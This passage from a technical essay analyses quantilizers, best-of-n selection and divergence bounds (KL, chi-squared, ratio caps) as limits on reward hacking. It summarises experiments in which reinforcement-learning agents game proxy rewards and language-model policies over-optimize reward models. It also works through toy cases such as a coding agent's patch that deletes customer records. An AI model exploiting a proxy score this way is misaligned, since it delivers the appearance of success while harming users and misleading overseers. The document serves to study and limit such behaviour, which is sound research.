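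A developer can make the theorem hold again by counting only the harms as cost. In the example, the base's expected cost is then 1,000 instead of 0.001, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 10,000, which is correct but no longer reassuring. According to MIRI, Taylor raised the same difficulty, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could easily be true of ordinary human decisions if small choices have large consequences years later.

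### Carey's three environments

Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, and the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game with the normal score as the proxy. The true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

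The base distributions were recordings of people playing, with 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the recordings and used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

The reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true scores in every task, including the two where Carey's theory did not guarantee this.

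The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. For the robot, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitating all the recordings, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, they were somewhat worse than imitation. So the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is fully true only for the reinforcement learning baseline.

The quantilizer guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only task where the hidden reward was never positive. Pinball was also the only task where lowering q had no clear effect even on the proxy score. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement over imitation. Carey notes that the networks learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. The top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about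 four games, so the results depend on how well a network can learn from a few examples as well as on the selection rule.

### Best-of-n obeys the same cost bound

Best-of-n also has a ratio cap, which follows from the probability $b^n-a^n$ that an answer covering the quantiles from a to b wins. The answer's base probability is b − a, and factoring gives

$$b^n-a^n=(b-a)\left(b^{n-1}+b^{n-2}a+\dots+a^{n-1}\right)\le n(b-a),$$

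because the bracket contains n terms and none is larger than 1. So no answer becomes more than n times as likely, and the expected cost is at most n times the base's. That is the quantilizer bound with q = 1/n. In the toy model, best-of-16 can raise the expected cost from 0.001 to at most 0.016. If the record-deleting patch has the top score, the actual figure is 0.0159.

A 1/16-quantilizer returns only answers from the top sixteenth, but best-of-16 picks an answer from outside it 36% of the time. The table assumes continuous scores and includes a third rule, a quantilizer with q = 2/17, because its answers rank as high on average as those of best-of-16.

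| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | Quantilizer, q = 2/17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 16 | 16 | 8.5 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 2.77 | 2.14 |
| Average quantile of the result | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| Chance of a result from the top 1% | 15% | 16% | 8.5% |

For the same ratio cap, the quantilizer gets a higher average rank than best-of-n, as the optimality theorem requires. When it matches the average rank of best-of-16, its worst-case cost is about half as large, but its KL divergence is higher. Which rule is milder therefore depends on the measure. A developer worried about unknown harms near the top of the ranking has reason to prefer the quantilizer despite its higher KL divergence.

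An exact quantilizer needs to know where the top fraction begins, which a developer can only estimate from samples. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggested best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. Another suggested drawing a pool and picking at random from its top fraction, but couldn't remember how good the approximation was. The ratio cap holds exactly for this second method. If the system draws N candidates and picks at random from the best m, each candidate has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so an answer with base probability p is returned with probability at most Np/m.

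Picking at random from the best 10 of 100 candidates makes any output at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the same cap as best-of-10. Its average quantile is 0.946, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for an exact 0.1-quantilizer. Drawing 100 candidates instead of 10 therefore improves the average result without raising the worst-case cost.

Imitating a target distribution with samples from the base distribution also takes a minimum number of draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses a result by Block and Polyanskiy in which this number depends on how much of the target's probability exceeds M times the reference's. For a q-quantilizer this excess is 1 − Mq, so imitating a 0.01-quantilizer to within 5% takes at least 95 draws. If the system has to return one of its draws, it needs 299, since with fewer it would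 miss the top 1% more than 5% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also uses ratios to the base policy, including the largest one, to analyse how well sampling can approximate a better policy. A distribution with a higher ratio cap therefore takes more draws to imitate, as well as being riskier.

### Repeated decisions

These caps apply to a single choice. A coding agent makes many choices while it fixes a bug, and if it quantilizes each one, the factors multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular pair of choices can become 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of 20 can become $10^{20}$ times as likely, provided it was rare enough to begin with. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) similarly bounds a related measure of divergence between whole runs of two policies, by raising the largest value for any single step to the power of the number of steps. This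 bound is typically "ultraconservative" because it assumes the worst case at every step.

How much this matters depends on where the cost comes from. Suppose an agent fixes 1,000 unrelated bugs, and the cost of each patch doesn't depend on the other patches. The quantilizer bound then holds for each patch separately, so the expected total cost is still at most ten times the base distribution's.

The bound fails when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose two patches are each harmless alone but together open a security hole. If the base distribution produces each patch 1% of the time, independently, the hole appears in 0.01% of cases. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to each choice could produce each patch 10% of the time, so the hole would appear in 1% of cases, a hundredfold increase. Checking each patch separately would not reveal the problem. This is one reason for the warning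 about repeated games in MIRI's announcement.

Choosing between complete runs avoids multiplying the caps from each step. DeepSWE's choice among 16 finished attempts, for example, has a ratio cap of 16 for the entire attempt, however many actions it contained. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 steps and wants an overall cap of 10 can discard only the lowest-scoring 11% of options at each step. But to select between complete runs, the agent has to produce many of them, and it can't always undo the effects of the ones it rejects.

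Other assumptions about cost lead to methods between these two. Two 2018 posts by Vanessa Kosoy, listed on the forum topic page *Quantilization*, deal with sequential problems. She assigns the unknown cost to states of the world, such as "the customer records are gone", and compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state, giving later visits less weight. If the new policy's weighted visits to each state are at most ten times the base policy's, its expected cost is also at most ten times the base's, regardless of the number of steps. Harm from a combination of actions counts only if the state records all the relevant earlier actions. If the state includes the whole history, the method again limits the probability of complete runs. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that efficiently finds the best such policy when the number of states is finite and the probabilities of moving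 between them are known.

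## What a divergence figure implies about gain, error and rare failures

The quantilizer theorem limits cost directly, but the best-of-n formula gives only a divergence in nats. A developer who knows that a system is within 1.84 nats of its base still has to work out how much error the selection could have added. That amount depends on how errors are distributed under the base, and the divergence figure is far less reassuring about rare failures than about average error.

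### From nats to average error

Let the *error* X of an answer be its proxy score minus its true value. Unlike cost, error can be negative. Let Q be the base distribution, P the distribution after selection or training, and K the KL divergence of P from Q. The *entropy inequality* holds for any function f of the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\;\le\; K+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f}\right].$$

To prove it, reweight Q in proportion to $e^f$. The divergence of P from this reweighted distribution is $K-\mathbb{E}_P[f]+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$, and a divergence is never negative.

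Now suppose that the error averages μ under the base and has *sub-Gaussian* tails, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{t(X-\mu)}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every t. Setting f = t(X − μ) and dividing by a positive t gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\mu\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. The result is the square-root bound:

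$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]\;\le\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

We can check the bound in the worst case, where the score is pure noise with a standard normal distribution. The best of 16 has an average error of 1.77, and the bound is √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92. For the best of 1,000, the average error is 3.24 and the bound is 3.44. The bound can't be improved without more information, because shifting the bell curve up by 1.92 gives a KL divergence of exactly 1.84 nats from the original.

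Both μ and σ depend on the base distribution. Suppose a checklist overrates one sampler's patches by 0.05 on average and another's by 0.40, with σ = 0.1 for both. Choosing the best of 16 patches gives a divergence of 1.84 nats in both cases, but the upper bound on the average error is 0.24 for the first sampler and 0.59 for the second. Training a sampler on the checklist can change both μ and σ.

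By the same inequality, true value can rise or fall by at most σ√(2K), where σ now describes the spread of true value under the base. Mroueh notes that no better algorithm can exceed this limit, because the tails of the reward under the reference policy determine it. He also covers the case where the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. For best-of-16, the gain in true value then differs from the gain in proxy score by at most 1.56ε.

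### The square root in measurements

The square root was familiar from experiments before Mroueh's analysis. In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they kept for validation. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold score as a function of d = √K:

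$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score first rises in proportion to √K, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The square-root bound is consistent with the rise but doesn't predict the peak, because it limits how much the score can change, not whether it rises or falls.

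Noise in the proxy score explains part of the lost gain. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selection increases each in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, half of any gain in score is error. But true value would still keep rising, so this kind of noise can't explain why it declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

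Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may be unrelated to the reward. Conversely, a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL.

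They also compared starting policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. So the more capable base did not reduce exploitation of the proxy. But they tried only two sizes, and neither policy had trained on the proxy beforehand.

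### The reward-blind condition

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and a policy uses the results to choose a relevant response. If its expected divergence from the base is at most K, its average true reward exceeds μ by at most

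$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The K term comes from the entropy inequality, and the other term comes from the data's limited coverage. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. Any gain must therefore come from the roughly 2pM compared responses that suit the prompt. If p is 1%, the data limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the divergence budget should grow with log(pM), since a larger budget risks over-optimizing against the proxy.

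The theorem explicitly requires a *reward-blind* base policy. The base can depend on which responses suit the prompt and which pairs the annotators compared, but it must be chosen independently of the rewards. Its average reward is then μ, and the proof uses this independence to show that rewards of responses drawn from it have sub-Gaussian tails around μ.

The theorem fails without this condition. Suppose the base already returns the best of 100 relevant responses by true reward, which puts its average 2.51σ above μ. A policy identical to this base has K = 0, so the formula gives a maximum gain of zero over μ, but the policy's actual gain is 2.51σ. Mroueh's version avoids the problem by measuring gain from the reference policy's own average. It holds for any reference policy with light enough tails, but in this example it leaves out the 2.51σ that the reference policy already had.

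Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and roughly 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels were flipped.

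The fit is good but doesn't rule out every alternative formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well (99.0% against 99.2%). The fits also test only how the peak depends on the amount of data, not how the gain depends on K. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was instruction-tuned, probably towards many of the qualities that the gold model rewards, so it is unlikely to be strictly reward-blind. The experiment measures gains from that model's own average, so the reported scaling applies only to improvement beyond that average.

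### A failure with a probability of one in a million

Average error can be small while a rare failure becomes common. Suppose the base distribution produces a patch that deletes customer records one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base. It makes any output at most 100 times as likely as the base does, so the chance of such a patch is at most 0.01%.

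If a developer knows only that a system is within 4.6 nats of the base, the failure could have a probability of about 38%. To see this, consider a system that returns the failure with probability x and otherwise behaves like the base. With a base probability of ε for the failure, its divergence is

$$x\log\frac{x}{\varepsilon}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.000001 and x = 0.38, the first term is 4.88 and the second is −0.30, so the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats. The failure has become 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 12.8, and the divergence weights it by the 38% probability of failure. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.01%, a bound on KL alone would have to be 0.00036 nats, about 13,000 times smaller than 4.6.

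Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Best-of-271 lies about 4.6 nats from the base and returns the record-deleting patch at most 0.027% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a limit on KL has no such cap, so if the patch has an extremely high proxy score, training can use most of the allowed KL to make that patch more likely.

The square-root bound also applies here, but σ must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, and the standard deviation of a rare failure is too small to do so. A failure that happens one time in a million has a standard deviation of 0.001. Using that as σ with K = 4.6 would give a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is more than 100 times too low. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 0.19, which gives a limit of 58%. This is valid but looser than the exact limit of 38%. A developer who estimates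 σ from the spread of a few thousand ordinary samples would make this mistake without noticing, because the samples would probably contain no failures.

### When errors have heavy tails

Some error distributions have no valid σ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. It proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution.

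Suppose the chance of an error above x under the base distribution is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, so the average error is 1.5. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000 increases the average by the same amount but requires only 0.0003 nats. The rarer, larger errors require less divergence because their probability under the base falls slowly as their size grows.

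Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold is equivalent to quantilizing with a smaller q. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all the remaining answers passed due to error. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. The quantilizer's cost bound holds in both cases, even though very strong selection gains almost nothing when the error is heavy-tailed.

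To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normally distributed for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat but harder to classify for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. So whether the tails look light can depend on where the text comes from as well as on the reward model.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that returning it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic behaviour in that reward model, although the search might have missed higher-scoring sequences. The proofs that light tails lead to good outcomes assume that error is independent of true value, which they say seems to be false in practice.

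### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to large increases in probability. For each answer, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the base distribution:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}-1\right)^2\right],\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\right|\le s\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

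Here s is the ordinary standard deviation of X under the base. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and requires only that X have finite variance under the base. A 0.01-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99. Any system with a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 from the base produces the one-in-a-million failure at most about 1% of the time. The corresponding upper bounds are 0.01% under the ratio cap and 38% under the KL limit.

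For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds the chi-squared divergence by (n−1)²/(2n−1). The table compares the resulting limits with actual gains for a normally distributed score and for the heavy-tailed distribution from the previous example. All figures are in standard deviations of the score under the base.

| n | Gain, normal | Gain, heavy-tailed | √(2K), valid only for light tails | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
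| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.53 | 2.69 | 7.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.91 | 3.44 | 22.34 |

For heavy-tailed scores, the gain exceeds the KL-based figure from n = 16 onwards but stays within the chi-squared limit. For normal scores, the chi-squared limit is correct but very loose at large n.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee improvement in true reward. They define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes true reward lower than the base policy's. The guarantee comes from splitting the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1−r²). Chi-squared divergence limits how much the remainder can rise, so

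$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²), so the policy must stay closer to the base when the proxy's correlation r is weak.

With r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, this inequality guarantees best-of-16 a gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations in true reward. The guarantee is strongest at five or six candidates, where it is 0.45, and disappears above about 20. The real gain may be much larger. But r, both standard deviations and the threshold for hacking are properties of the base policy. If the base policy already has poor true reward, a system can do equally badly without counting as reward hacking under this definition.

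Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the actions can miss a rare choice with very different results, such as a small turn of the steering wheel next to a cliff. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was shorter total commuting time. Penalizing occupancy gave better true reward than penalizing actions in all four settings. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty and often gave a higher true reward. The method needs an additional network to estimate the divergence, because developers can't calculate occupancy directly.

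### When more candidates start to hurt

None of these bounds gives the number of candidates, n, at which true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this point the *hacking threshold*. The paper presents a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If the theorem holds, a developer who finds a peak knows that no higher n will give a better one.

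As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose that true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-n rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at around n = 45, and then climbs towards 1 as the pool becomes likely to include an answer from the top 0.1%. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. A test with a few dozen candidates therefore can't show what happens with thousands, unless there is reason to think that true reward doesn't change direction again near the top of the ranking.

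When the true reward has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues can find it with their HedgeTune algorithm. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n at which the true reward stops rising. They tested it with small proxy models and a gold reward model, AlpacaRM, on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the true reward rose and then fell, they could stop at the peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. The calibration requires true scores from human judges or a more expensive model. It also applies only to the sampler that produced the answers, so a developer would have to repeat it after further training.

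In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two draws from the reference model is better. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so when its output is compared with a fresh draw from that model, the proxy and the true reward disagree at most n times as often.

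Suppose the proxy misjudges 1% of pairs and scores never tie. The best of 16 beats a fresh draw 94% of the time by the proxy's ranking. Up to 16 percentage points of that could be error, so the true win rate is at least 78%. This guaranteed minimum peaks at 81% for n = 9 and is gone by n = 100.

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate if the developer chooses n well. To remove the penalty for a larger pool, they propose the sampled version of a quantilizer. For example, picking at random from the best 10 of 100 candidates caps the ratio at 10, so the error can account for at most 10 points of the 95% proxy win rate, and the true win rate is at least 85%. Drawing more candidates while keeping the same top fraction doesn't weaken this guarantee.

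Win rate is a poor measure of rare, severe failures because a patch that deletes customer records counts as one loss, the same as a patch with a slightly worse fix. If the proxy's only mistake is to give the top score to a patch with a base probability of one in a million, it misranks about two pairs in a million. The true win rate of best-of-16 then barely changes, even though the patch is 16 times as likely as before.

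## What changes when the sampler was trained on the same score

The argument that selection is mild usually combines a theorem with a fact about a particular sampler. For example, the theorem might be that best-of-16 makes any failure at most 16 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and the fact might be that one in a thousand of the sampler's patches deletes customer records. Together, they imply that the selected patch has at most a 1.6% chance of deleting customer records.

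Suppose the developer now trains that sampler, π₀, on the proxy score and still selects the best of 16 candidates. The theorem still holds, but the candidates now come from the trained sampler, π₁, while the one-in-a-thousand figure describes π₀. The 1.6% limit therefore no longer follows. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this, because the outdated figure is one of its premises.

The divergence bound, by contrast, assumes nothing about the sampler, so training can't make its premises false. For best-of-16, the formula gives 1.84 nats as the divergence from the sampler itself, and it is a mistake to read this as the distance from a model that never trained on the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one can measure the KL divergence of best-of-n from any other policy, but the formula doesn't give that value.

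Aouad and colleagues' gain bound differs from the others because it assumes a reward-blind base, and training on the score can break that assumption.

### When training reproduces best-of-m

In one idealized case we can calculate the total exactly. Some training methods aim to make a model produce in a single attempt what best-of-n would have selected. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, which Google DeepMind used to fine-tune several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1. Taking the best of N draws from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² draws from the original, so the method can train in small steps. In each round, the model learns to match best-of-2 from a reference, which is a recent version of itself, and the reference is then updated. Ten perfect rounds would reproduce best-of-1,024 from the original model. *Faster WIND*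 (2024) describes the same kind of moving reference.

The rule extends to stages of different sizes. Let u be an answer's quantile under π₀, and let π₁ reproduce best-of-m from π₀ exactly. A draw from π₁ falls below u with probability $u^m$. If the system then takes the best of n draws from π₁ by the same score, the winner falls below u with probability

$$\left(u^m\right)^n = u^{mn}.$$

That is the distribution of best-of-mn from π₀. We calculated the values in the table for a final step of best-of-16, with continuous scores. For the last column, we assume that scores under π₀ follow a standard normal distribution.

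| What π₁ reproduces | Divergence of the last step from π₁ | Sum of the two steps' figures | True divergence from π₀ | Average final score, in standard deviations above π₀'s mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ itself | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 3.67 | 4.55 | 2.8 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.84 | 5.45 | 6.38 | 3.4 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.84 | 7.74 | 8.68 | 4.0 |

In the last row, a developer who reports only the final selection gives 1.84 nats for a system that matches best-of-16,000 from the original distribution. Adding the 5.91 nats from training is better but still falls short. The shortfall is

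$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)\left(1-\frac1n\right),$$

which is always below one nat. The formula subtracts up to one nat for each step, but a single choice among 16,000 candidates involves only one such subtraction, so adding the two figures subtracts too much.

If the score is pure noise, the last column is all error. The square-root bound from the previous section, applied with 1.84 nats and π₀'s mean, would limit the average error to 1.92. But if π₁ matches best-of-1,000, its average error is already 3.24 before any selection. The bound for 8.68 nats is 4.17, and the true average is below it, at about 4.

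The effect on cost is just as large. In the toy model with 1,000 equally likely patches, best-of-16 from π₀ returns the top-scoring patch 1.6% of the time. A π₁ that reproduces best-of-1,000 produces that patch 63% of the time in a single draw, and best-of-16 from π₁ returns it almost every time. The cost bound relative to π₁ still holds, but it only limits the probability of returning that patch to 16 times 63%, which is more than 100% and therefore no limit at all.

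Quantilizers combine even more simply. Keeping the top fraction q₁ of π₀ and then the top fraction q₂ of the result keeps the top q₁q₂ of π₀. If no answer straddles a cut-off, the divergences add exactly. A 0.1-quantilizer followed by a 1/16-quantilizer has a divergence of log 10 + log 16 = log 160, or 5.08 nats. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that restricting a distribution to a set of probability A gives a divergence of −log A for every Rényi order, so the average and the worst case are equal.

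A quantilizer on top of a trained sampler can be much more selective than its value of q indicates. If π₁ reproduces best-of-1,000 from π₀, its top tenth corresponds to the top 0.0105% of π₀, so a developer who chose q = 0.1 to be cautious would be selecting about one answer in 9,500.

All of this assumes that training reproduces best-of-m perfectly and that both steps rank answers the same way. Real training only approximates its target, and some methods have a different target. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a generator specifically to supply candidates for best-of-N at inference time. Such a generator learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, which give the later selection more to choose from. The product mn therefore models the case where both steps favor the same answers, and is not a forecast for any particular system.

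### Selection that helps before training and harms after it

A small example shows why the sampler's training history matters for true quality as well as for distance. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works out a model with five possible answers. Their base probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The proxy ranks the answers in that order, from worst to best, so it orders the three common answers correctly but wrongly places the two rare ones above the best answer.

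Random draws have an average true reward of 0.31. Wahi finds that as n increases, best-of-n first raises this average to a peak of about 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10 as it selects the rarest answer more often.

Suppose we train the sampler in the example until it reproduces best-of-8, the setting with the highest average true reward. The trained sampler, π₁, averages 0.68. Taking the best of 16 draws from π₁ is the same as taking the best of 128 from the untrained sampler, π₀, and the average true reward drops to 0.26. That is lower than the average for a single draw from π₀. The best of 16 draws from π₀ would have averaged 0.63.

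So the same selection procedure doubles true reward for π₀ and more than halves it for π₁. A developer who tuned the number of candidates on π₀ would choose eight, but the best number for π₁ is one.

Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates the most common answer instead of the rarest ones. Selection with that proxy does harm from the start, because there is no range of n over which it mostly picks real improvements. Training can create the same problem when errors that were too rare to matter at n = 16 become common. Each additional candidate then makes such an error more likely to be selected.

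### Why the two divergences do not add

Outside these special cases, the total depends on which answers training made more likely and which of them selection then picks. Write P for the final distribution. For any answer, the log of the ratio P/π₀ is the log of P/π₁ plus the log of π₁/π₀. Averaging over the answers that the final system returns gives an exact split, which *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) uses in one of its proofs:

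$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_1)+\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The best-of-n formula bounds the first term. The second term is the average of log(π₁/π₀) over the selected answers. This is different from the divergence of π₁ from π₀, which might be reported for a training run and averages the same log ratio over draws from π₁.

The answers that best-of-n selects have high proxy scores. If training used the same score, they tend to be the answers that training made more likely, so selection favors the answers for which log(π₁/π₀) is largest. With m = 1,000 and n = 16, log(π₁/π₀) averages 5.91 nats over draws from π₁ and 6.85 nats over the selected answers. A developer who has kept a copy of π₀ can estimate the second average by computing the probability of each selected answer under both models.

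Ordinary distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) states that KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergences don't satisfy it. So a system's divergence from π₀ can exceed the sum of the divergences across its two steps, as in the table above.

The final system can also be closer to π₀. If training makes an exploit more common and a good filter then removes every answer that uses it, the selected answers are ones that training made slightly less likely. The second term is then negative, and the final system may be almost identical to a filtered π₀.

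Weaker inequalities do hold. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives one that links Rényi divergences of different orders. The paper on exact simulation combines KL with chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_0)\le 2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_1)+\log\left(1+\chi^2(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)\right).$$

Mroueh's chi-squared bound for best-of-1,000 gives 9.89 nats, which is above the true value of 8.68. Computing it requires the chi-squared divergence between the trained and original samplers, which depends heavily on a few answers whose probability rose enormously.

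Ratio caps are better behaved. If training makes no answer more than C times as likely and best-of-n makes none more than n times as likely, no answer becomes more than nC times as likely:

$$\frac{P}{\pi_0}=\frac{P}{\pi_1}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\le nC.$$

The Rényi divergence of infinite order, which *Shifted Composition III* (2024) defines as the logarithm of this cap, is therefore an exception to the rule and satisfies the triangle inequality. The final system's expected cost is then at most nC times π₀'s. This bound holds for any training history, provided that C is finite and the developer knows it, but its usefulness depends on the size of C.

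### How large the training factor can be

A common way to train a model on a score is to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from π₀, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh both give the ideal solution:

$$\pi_1(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right].$$

Here r(y) is the proxy score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This *tilted* distribution multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

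If scores run from 0 to 1, then Z is at least 1 and no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. For β = 0.05 that is $e^{20}$, or about 490 million. The factor comes close to this limit when almost all of π₀'s answers score near 0 and a rare one scores 1. If π₀ already averages $\bar r$, a tighter cap follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\le e^{(1-\bar r)/\beta}.$$

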